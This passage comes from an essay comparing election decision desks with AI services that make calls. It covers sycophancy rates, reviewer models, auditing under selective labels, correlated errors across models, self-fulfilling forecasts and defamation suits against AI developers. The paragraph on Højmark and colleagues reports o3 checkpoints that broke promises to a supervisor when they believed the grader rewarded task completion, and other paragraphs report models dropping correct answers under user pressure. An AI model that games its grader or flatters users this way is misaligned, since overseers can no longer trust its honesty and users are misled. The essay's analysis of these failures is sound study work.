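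Gorbett and colleagues also offer a check that doesn't require knowing who won. A service asks each of two models separately whether candidate A won and whether candidate B won. If both models accept both claims, they share an error, because only one claim can be true. The check misses the worse case, in which both models accept the false claim and reject the true one. For races with a large audience, a person should have the final say.

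A reviewer's refusal to approve a statement has to stop it, whoever the reviewer is. In Baltimore County, the safety team cancelled a false gun alert, but armed officers still searched a boy.

### Distance from people who want an answer

Decision desks try to keep campaigns, rivals and executives from influencing the call. An AI system also deals with parties who have a stake in its answer, including the person asking.

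Users can easily get models to abandon correct answers. In *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026), asking "Are you sure?" changed the answer in 4 to 11 percent of cases. When users asserted something false, models abandoned an initially correct judgement in 13 to 27.5 percent of trials. Rates depend heavily on the setup. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) cites earlier work in which the same question changed 46 percent of answers. Users don't need to sound authoritative. *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026), which tested models that handle both images and text, found that simply stating the wrong answer swayed 58 percent of replies, compared with 45 percent for an appeal to authority.

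A service could keep the user's opinion from the component that makes the call by first rewriting "McSally won, right?" as a neutral question about the state of the race and passing on only that question. Research cited in *Are You Sure You're Sure?* supports this approach, finding that phrasing the user's input as a question instead of an assertion substantially changed how much models deferred. Training also helps. The training in *Pressure, What Pressure?* (2026) reduced deference to a suggested wrong answer by 15 to 17 points in five models, but it cut retreats under follow-up questions by only 0 to 4 points. For follow-up questions, the decision desk's rule that a call changes only when new evidence arrives is better, since "Are you sure?" provides none.

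It is harder to keep the grader from influencing a model's decisions. In reinforcement learning, an automated grader scores a model's outputs, and training strengthens whatever scores well, so a model can learn to aim at the score itself. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, looked for this in versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a training run that included no safety training. They trained one copy of each version on invented documents describing a grader that rewards finishing the task and company leaders who prefer honesty. They trained a second copy on documents in which the grader rewards honesty and the leaders prefer finishing the task. Each copy then faced a coding task that it could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

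| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke it when the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version's honesty depended largely on what it had learned about its grader. OpenAI did not release these models, and the invented documents made the conflict unusually stark. Still, a grader that rewards confident answers could teach a model to make confident calls. This resembles the pressure at Fox, where executives worried about what their viewers wanted to hear.

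A decision desk can take certain decisions out of the hands of people who care about ratings, even though those people pay the analysts' salaries. Similarly, an AI developer cannot separate a model from the grader that shaped it, but it can put the rule for making calls in code that the model cannot alter, penalise wrong answers in training, and keep the staff who set the threshold apart from those responsible for growth. It can also run tests like Højmark's before release, because ordinary tests cannot distinguish a model that aims to please its grader from an honest one when the grader rewards honesty.

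### Explanation, retraction and a public record

When a candidate claims victory before the Associated Press has called the race, the AP reports the speech, notes that it has not declared a winner and explains why. With each call, a chatbot could give the figures behind it, their source and time, and the condition that would have made the call wrong.

This practice has less evidence behind it than the others, and some of that evidence is discouraging. In the tool experiments, models that had noticed a conflict in their reasoning usually left it out of the answer. A model's explanation of why it reached a conclusion may also be unreliable. This matters less if the explanation consists of figures that readers can check, as the AP's did in Pennsylvania.

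Retraction requires the service to record which data each reply relied on. If the AP withdrew a call, software could find every reply that had repeated it and place a correction in the same conversation. The service can avoid the privacy problems that a log of who asked about which race would raise, because it only needs to link replies to data. It can show the correction when the user next opens the conversation.

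A published record should count calls, abstentions and false calls, along with how long answers took. OpenAI reports the first three for SimpleQA, but those figures come from a test rather than live use. Following a suggestion by Kalai and colleagues, an auditor could also ask a system the same questions at several confidence targets and check whether its error rate falls as the target rises. Developers could still make their results look better by choosing what counts as an error. *Certified Against Which Oracle?*, a study of systems that turn questions into database queries, found that the reported risk depends on how researchers label answers as correct. An outside body should therefore do the labelling.

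### A close race at 11 p.m.

Arizona's 2018 Senate race shows how the six practices would fit together. When the state paused its count on election night, the Republican Martha McSally led the Democrat Kyrsten Sinema by more than 13,000 votes, according to AP (2020). Suppose a user asks a present-day AI service at 11 p.m. who won, and the service's data feed shows an estimated 700,000 votes outstanding, the number officials later counted before AP made its call.

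The service first works out that a call for McSally would be wrong if Sinema won more than 50.9 percent of the outstanding votes (½ + 13,000 ÷ 1,400,000). It then looks for reasons why she might, and finds that most of those votes are in areas where she is ahead. Its model gives her, say, a 75 percent chance of winning, far below the 99.5 percent needed for a call, so the service can't call the race for either candidate and abstains. Since officials have many ordinary ballots left to count, the right label is "too early to call".

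Suppose a bad update arrives a minute later, cutting Sinema's total by 117,000 and lifting McSally's lead to 130,000. Sinema would then appear to need 59.3 percent, which looks much harder. But a running total should not fall, so the code keeps the previous figures and alerts a member of staff. If the false figures reached the model, it might well base its answer on them.

Meanwhile the first model finds a web page announcing McSally's victory and drafts a reply saying she has won. The reviewing model sees the condition and the county figures but not the draft's argument, and it refuses to approve the reply. In case both models make the same mistake, a rule in the code also blocks any unhedged statement about a winner until the AP has called the race.

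The user had typed that McSally won and asked the service to confirm it. Neither model received that wording, so a user who had typed the same thing about Sinema would get the same reply. The reply might read, "Nobody has won yet. McSally leads by about 13,000 votes, but about 700,000 are uncounted, mostly in areas where Sinema is ahead. Sinema would win with 51 percent of them." It would also give the source and time of the count, and mention McSally's claim of victory only as a claim.

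Six days later the AP declared Sinema the winner. She won about 55 percent of the late votes and finished just under 56,000 votes ahead. The service adds the result to the conversation and enters the 11 p.m. reply in its public record as an abstention that took six days to resolve.

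## Practices that depend on conditions AI systems lack

The AI service in the Arizona example could publicly record its 11 p.m. reply as a sound abstention because officials later finished counting and certified Sinema's win. Decision desks benefit from that check and several other conditions they did not create, but many AI calls are made without them.

### Calls that nobody checks

Certification eventually reveals the winner of every race, whether a desk called it correctly, incorrectly or not at all. For many AI calls, the correct answer becomes known only if the system gave one particular answer. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026), a study of heart attack prediction, calls this the selective labels problem, in which a prior decision determines which outcomes anyone observes. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) takes the standard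 example, bail, from a 2017 study. A court learns whether a defendant would return for trial only if the judge releases him.

Suppose 10,000 people ask a chatbot whether they can still register to vote. Those told "yes" try to register, and officials turn some of them away, while those told "no" give up.

| Chatbot's answer (invented example) | People | Wrong answers | Wrong answers that come to light |
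|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes, you can still register" | 8,000 | 80 | 80 |
| "No, it is too late" | 2,000 | 300 | 0 |
| All answers | 10,000 | 380 | 80 |

A developer who counts complaints would put the error rate at 0.8 percent, when it is 3.8 percent. If the developer then trained the chatbot to reduce complaints, it would learn to say "no" more often, because people who are told it is too late never complain, even when the answer is wrong.

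Most errors can be in the cases that nobody checks. *Who Is the Regression About?* (2026) compared an AI model's labels for LinkedIn records with blind readings of the same records, and estimated that the model missed 22 cases for every one it flagged wrongly. A reviewer who checked only the flagged records would have found none of the misses.

The developer in the example can fix the problem by looking up the correct answer for a random sample of the people who heard "no". A sample of 200 should contain about 30 errors, which is enough to conclude that between 200 and 400 of the 2,000 answers were wrong.

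Most services prefer to have reviewers check doubtful answers, so they have to correct their error estimates for that choice. Suppose staff review every low-confidence answer and one in 50 of the rest, and find 100 errors in the first group and 4 in the second. Each of those 4 represents 50 errors, so the best estimate is 300 errors in total, not 104. *Designing Service Systems from Textual Evidence* (2026) proves that an estimate that ignores how answers were chosen for review can stay wrong however many audits a service carries out.

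Gibbs, Tibshirani and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing*, turned this kind of weighting into a procedure that runs while decisions arrive. An expert reviews every decision whose confidence score falls below a threshold, plus a random share γ of those above it. When a spot check exposes an error above the threshold, the threshold rises, so the expert sees more. When a review exposes an error below it, the threshold drops a little. The share of errors that escape review then settles at whatever level the operator chose, to within:

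(1 ÷ η + 1 ÷ γ) ÷ *n*

Here η sets how far the threshold moves each time, and *n* is the expected number of errors so far. With η at 0.1 and a 2 percent spot check, the margin is 60 ÷ *n*. That is one percentage point after 6,000 errors, but 100 points after 60 errors, which guarantees nothing. The method therefore suits systems that make many errors. Unlike conformal prediction, it does not require new cases to resemble old ones, but it assumes that the expert is always right.

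Audits work when there is a fact to look up, such as a registration deadline on a state website. No record shows whether a detained defendant would have returned to court. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) describes newer statistical methods that extract more information from such incomplete records, though they still only estimate what would have happened. The direct way to find out is to release some defendants at random, but few courts would agree to that.

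### A thousand false calls a day

The AP made roughly 16,000 race calls in 2026, counting the primaries. At 99.9 percent accuracy, about 16 of them would be wrong. An AI system with the same accuracy that makes a million calls a day would get 1,000 wrong daily, reaching 16 errors in about 23 minutes. To make only 16 errors in a year, it could be wrong no more than about once in 23 million calls.

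The New York Times asked Oumi, an AI startup, to test the accuracy of Google's AI Overviews, the summaries at the top of search results. The Star's *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?* (2026), a reprint of the Times report, says that Oumi ran 4,326 searches and found 85 percent of the answers accurate in October 2025 and 91 percent in February 2026, after Google upgraded the underlying model. Google handles more than 5 trillion searches a year. *Google AI Overviews* (Chandler, 2026) puts the resulting number of wrong summaries at about 225 billion a year, or some 600 million a day. This estimate presumably assumes that about half of searches produce a summary, since 9 percent of 5 trillion is 450 billion.

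Google objected that the test questions came from a benchmark with mistakes in it and did not resemble what people search for. Oumi also graded the answers with an AI system, which can make mistakes. These are fair criticisms of the 9 percent figure, but they hardly affect the point about volume. Even if only one summary in 1,000 were wrong, that would be nearly 7 million wrong summaries a day.

At that scale, nobody can investigate each false call the way Florida's two were investigated, with a congressional hearing and several outside reviews. Even routine checking takes a lot of labor. A 2 percent spot check of a million calls a day means 20,000 reviews, which at two minutes each is a full day's work for more than 80 people. The checking therefore falls to users, who often lack what they need to do it. Oumi found that the summaries became more accurate between October and February but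 also harder to verify, as the share of accurate summaries linking to pages that did not fully support them rose from 37 to 56 percent.

For most errors by AI systems, totals exaggerate the harm, since each wrong answer usually reaches one person, who may have asked out of idle curiosity. This is a good reason not to compare 1,000 wrong answers with 1,000 false race calls. But a wrong answer to a question such as when a voting deadline falls may cause the person who asked to lose their vote.

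A service can make fewer separate calls by reusing one determination for each question. Suppose that 900,000 of its million daily questions are versions of the same 2,000. People could approve those 2,000 answers, as the AP's editors approve calls. At an error rate of one in 1,000, the other 100,000 questions would produce about 100 errors a day, compared with 1,000 for the full million. But a wrong approved answer would reach an average of 450 people a day. The remaining questions are too varied for anyone to approve the answers in advance, so the service would still answer them without human approval.

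### Rival services that make the same mistakes

In 2020, a viewer who switched to CNN after Fox called Arizona for Biden saw that CNN still considered the race undecided. Someone who checks one chatbot's answer against another's gets this kind of warning only if the second chatbot doesn't make the same mistake.

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Elliot Kim and three co-authors measured how often that happens. They took hundreds of models' answers to multiple-choice questions on two public leaderboards and, for each pair of models, looked at the questions both got wrong.

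| Leaderboard | Models | Both gave the same wrong answer | Expected from random wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 349 | 42% | 13% |
| Helm | 71 | 60% | 33% |

More accurate models shared more errors even after the researchers controlled for company and architecture, so the most accurate ones may be the least useful for checking one another. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer 99.9 percent of the time, although no public statement connects them.

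Some of this is unavoidable, since tempting wrong answers tempt everyone. What the public needs to know is how often every available service is wrong at once, and pairwise comparisons can't tell them. Consider three models, A, B and C, and two invented sets of four questions:

| Question | Models wrong in set 1 | Models wrong in set 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B and C | none |
| 2 | A | A and B |
| 3 | B | A and C |
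| 4 | C | B and C |

In both sets, each model gets two questions wrong and each pair of models is wrong together on exactly one question, so every pairwise statistic is identical. But in set 1 all three models are wrong on the same question, one of the four, while in set 2 at least one model is right on each question.

*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) proves this point in general and measures the rate for 67 models from 21 providers. All 67 were wrong on 17 of 330 competition mathematics problems, or 5.2 percent, while a statistical model fitted to their pairwise correlations predicted 2.3 percent. Because 17 is a small count, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3 to 8 percent. Models that all fail on a problem may also give different wrong answers, which would at least alert someone who compared them.

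Unanimity is the more dangerous case because AI judges can make the same errors. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, nine models judged how pairs of sentences were logically related, and their answers were checked against the majority view of 100 people. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9 percent of the time, compared with 99.99 percent if their errors had been independent. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that a unanimous verdict from ten judges provided about as much evidence as 3.5 independent judges would, and that changing the model family, prompt style or training seed did not remove the shared errors.

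Shared errors can also lead every firm to reject the same applicants. Kim's team simulated a job market in which each firm interviews the quarter of applicants it ranks highest. With 20 firms ranking at random, about 0.3 percent of applicants would get no interview (0.75²⁰). When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20 percent got none. *Monocultural Biases* (2026) suggests that similar training after the initial stage may give hiring models similar biases, particularly about age, and that auditing models one at a time would miss the result.

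The same simulation also found advantages to similarity. When the firms competed for staff, those that used the latest models hired the best-qualified people, even though these models were more alike than a random selection. Applicants who received offers had more of them to choose from. Some of the people who got no interview were presumably poor candidates. The public would often be right to prefer several accurate services that share mistakes over several less accurate ones that make different mistakes.

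Mixing providers recovers some of the lost independence, as it did for pairs of AI reviewers. But *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) warns that different company names are weak evidence of independence, and recommends measuring how models behave. An outside body could ask the main services the same questions every month and publish how often all of them were wrong. This would not make the services independent, because they learn from much the same internet. Independence would require a separate source of facts, such as an election office.

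### No certification afterwards

Officials keep counting votes whatever the networks announce, so a false race call does not put the wrong person in office. Even Gore's concession was not legally binding.

When software acts on an AI system's call, a later authority may have nothing left to decide. If an AI system labels a payment as fraudulent and the bank's software freezes the account, the customer's rent goes unpaid that day. A trading program that sells shares on a false report cannot buy them back at the old price. The agent that cancelled a traveller's flight in the AgentAbstain tests did the same kind of damage. In the problem that Gibbs and colleagues define, any error the expert does not review likewise goes into the final outcome.

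Race calls are also losing some of this protection. When a prediction market pays out based on the networks' calls, those calls become final for its bettors weeks before certification.

The simplest fix is to delay when decisions take effect. Suppose an AI system makes 10,000 decisions a day and 100 are wrong. If each takes effect after 24 hours, and complaints and checks expose 80 of the errors in that time, only 20 do damage. However, the 9,900 people whose decisions were right also have to wait a day. An operator can shorten the wait for actions that are easy to undo and lengthen it for the rest.

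A separate authority that makes the result final offers stronger protection, but only if it has its own evidence. Election officials examine ballots rather than judge whether the AP's explanation of a call is convincing. A bank employee who approves an account closure after reading the AI system's summary is checking only how the summary reads, and will usually agree with it. To check the decision itself, she would need to see the transactions and hear from the customer. A final authority can still be wrong, as Lucas County's incomplete certified total showed.

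Neither repair works when a call is useless if delayed and acting on a false one does lasting harm. Earthquake warnings are urgent, but a false one only sends people under a table for a minute. A school gun alert is urgent and also dangerous when false, as the case of the boy in Baltimore County showed. An operator can sometimes separate the urgent response from the dangerous one, so that the alert locks the doors at once but a person looks at the image before anyone sends armed officers. Otherwise, the choice is to accept the false alarms or do without the system.

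### Calls that make themselves true

A network that calls a race after the polls close cannot change how anyone voted. Many AI determinations concern matters that are still open, and the people who hear them can affect the outcome. Researchers call this performative prediction. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) describes it as prediction that can change what it predicts and so make itself wrong or true.

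The economist Oskar Morgenstern thought the effect made published economic forecasts impossible, because people would respond to any forecast and invalidate it, as *Performative Prediction* (2023) recounts. In the 1950s three other scholars found a way out. Let *f*(*p*) be the actual chance of an event once the public has heard a forecast of *p*. The forecast is accurate if:

*f*(*p*) = *p*

If *f* changes smoothly, some forecast always satisfies this. The actual chance can't be below 0 when the forecast is 0, or above 1 when the forecast is 1, so the two must be equal at some forecast from 0 to 1.

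An accurate forecast of this kind may still be bad to publish. Suppose an event has a 20 percent chance if the forecast is zero, and each 10-point increase in the forecast raises the real chance by 6 points. Then *f*(*p*) = 0.2 + 0.6*p*, and the accurate forecast is 50 percent. A forecaster who announced 50 percent would be perfectly calibrated, but would have raised the chance of the event by 30 points. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) shows that forecasters can always find calibrated predictions efficiently, even by stricter standards of calibration, but cautions that these predictions are not always desirable.

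The problem is worse for an unhedged call, which can only forecast 0 or 1, because both may be wrong. If a navigation service tells every driver that a bridge is clear, they all take it and it jams, but if it tells them the bridge is jammed, they stay away and it clears. The service can be right only by hedging, abstaining or telling different drivers different things.

A false call makes itself true if the outcome depends on the people who hear the call, they react in ways that bring that outcome about, and enough of them hear it. Suppose a sound bank can pay out 30 percent of its deposits at short notice, and customers holding 5 percent of deposits withdraw their money in a normal week. A chatbot wrongly states that the bank is about to fail, and half of the other customers who hear this withdraw their money too. If deposits are spread evenly, the bank runs out of cash once about 53 percent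 of those other customers have heard the claim (0.25 ÷ 0.475). One chatbot may not reach that many people, but several that repeat the same web page might.

Afterwards, the record would list the chatbot's call as correct. An audit would not catch the problem, because an audit compares the call with the outcome, and the two would match. The developer might even conclude that the system had spotted trouble before anyone else.

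There is little evidence so far on how strongly AI forecasts influence people. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* followed 179 questions on the forecasting site Metaculus that were open both before and after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022. Human forecasts moved toward the models' forecasts, but the shift was no longer statistically significant after accounting for everyone learning the truth over time. The study had only a 23 percent chance of detecting an effect of the size it measured. Metaculus users are also unusually careful forecasters, so people who ask a chatbot whether their savings are safe may react quite differently.

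The networks' rule against calling a state before its polls close is the best protection against self-confirming calls, because a call made after the polls close can no longer affect the outcome. An AI service can follow the same rule for events with a closing time, such as votes, auctions and exams. When a service forecasts many similar cases, such as which students will fail a course, it can also withhold its forecasts from a random group and compare that group's results with the others'. Neither method works for a single bank or a person's reputation, because there is no closing time and no comparison group. In those cases, a service can avoid the problem only by reporting the known facts without a verdict.

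### Who answers for a false call

After the Florida calls, the people responsible were easy to identify. Congress questioned them because they had approved the calls or ran the organisations that made them, not because a court had found the calls unlawful.

Courts are still working out who is responsible for an AI system's call, mainly through defamation cases. In American law, Section 230 protects websites from liability for what their users post. The Hoover Institution's *Can AI Libel You?* (2026), a discussion with the law professor Eugene Volokh, starts from the premise that this protection does not cover content a company's own AI generates. But a plaintiff still has to prove the ordinary elements of defamation, some of which are hard to apply to AI.

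In May 2025, a Georgia court rejected radio host Mark Walters's claim against OpenAI. ChatGPT had given a journalist false information about him, but the journalist did not believe it, according to PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI generated claims*. The court also gave weight to OpenAI's warnings to users and found no evidence that anyone at the company could have known that this answer would probably be false.

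Robby Starbuck, an American activist, has got further against Google. He alleges that its AI products produced 22 false statements about him between August and October 2025, including that he had criminal convictions. In *Starbuck v. Google LLC*, Judge Adams (2026) refused to dismiss the case on 24 July 2026. Under Delaware law, a claim survives a motion to dismiss if it could possibly succeed, so the ruling did not find Google liable. Google had accepted for the purposes of its motion that an AI output can be defamatory.

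The hardest element for Starbuck to prove is "actual malice", which a public figure must show. It means that the publisher knew a statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. When the publisher is an organisation, the plaintiff must show this state of mind in the people responsible for the publication. This would be easier with a race call, because specific analysts propose it and an executive approves it. Nobody at Google individually approved the statements about Starbuck.

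He answers that Google knew because he had told it. Its legal department received his letters on 31 July and 12 August 2025, before any of the 22 statements. Adams treated the letters as possible evidence of malice and, citing Dominion's lawsuit against Fox, noted that a refusal to retract can also be evidence of it. If that reasoning survives the trial, a developer may be liable mainly for what its system repeats after a warning, and may owe nothing for the first false statement. People who are not public figures may have an easier case, since in some states they need to prove only negligence.

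A German court went further on 28 May 2026, when it held Google liable for AI Overviews that had tied two Munich publishers to fraudulent schemes, according to PPC Land's *Munich court holds Google liable for AI Overviews defamation*. Google argued that users could check the linked sources and knew not to trust AI blindly. Connor (2026), in *German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers*, reports that the judges rejected both arguments because the summary was a self-contained statement and therefore Google's own. The order is preliminary (UTS, 2026), and Google said it would appeal. But the court was right to doubt that the links are much of a safeguard, since many links in Oumi's test did not fully support even accurate summaries.

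Lawsuits also move far more slowly than AI calls. Wolf River Electric, a Minnesota solar company, served a lawsuit on Google in March 2025 over a false claim in an AI Overview, and said the defamation had cost it $24.7 million in 2024. In January 2026, a judge was still deciding which court should hear the case, and ruled that Google had asked too late to move it to federal court (The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog). Google said it had acted quickly to fix the error, but PPC Land found that on 11 November 2025, a search for complaints about the company still produced a statement that Minnesota's attorney general was suing it.

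Developers can fix part of this without waiting for the courts. A company can name a person who is responsible for its unhedged public statements, give the public a way to reach that person, and promise to correct or remove a false statement within a day. This would also produce the notice that is central to the Starbuck case, which may be why a company's lawyers would advise against it. The law could weaken these incentives further. In July 2026, Delaware officials proposed a legal structure that would give corporate personhood to firms that run autonomously, according to Claims Journal (2026). Courts looking for malice in the people responsible for a statement might then have nobody to examine.

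Defamation law also does not cover most of the false calls that matter in an election. A plaintiff must show that the statement was about her and damaged her reputation. A voter who misses a registration deadline because a chatbot gave her the wrong date can show neither. None of these cases tested whether she could recover anything under another law.
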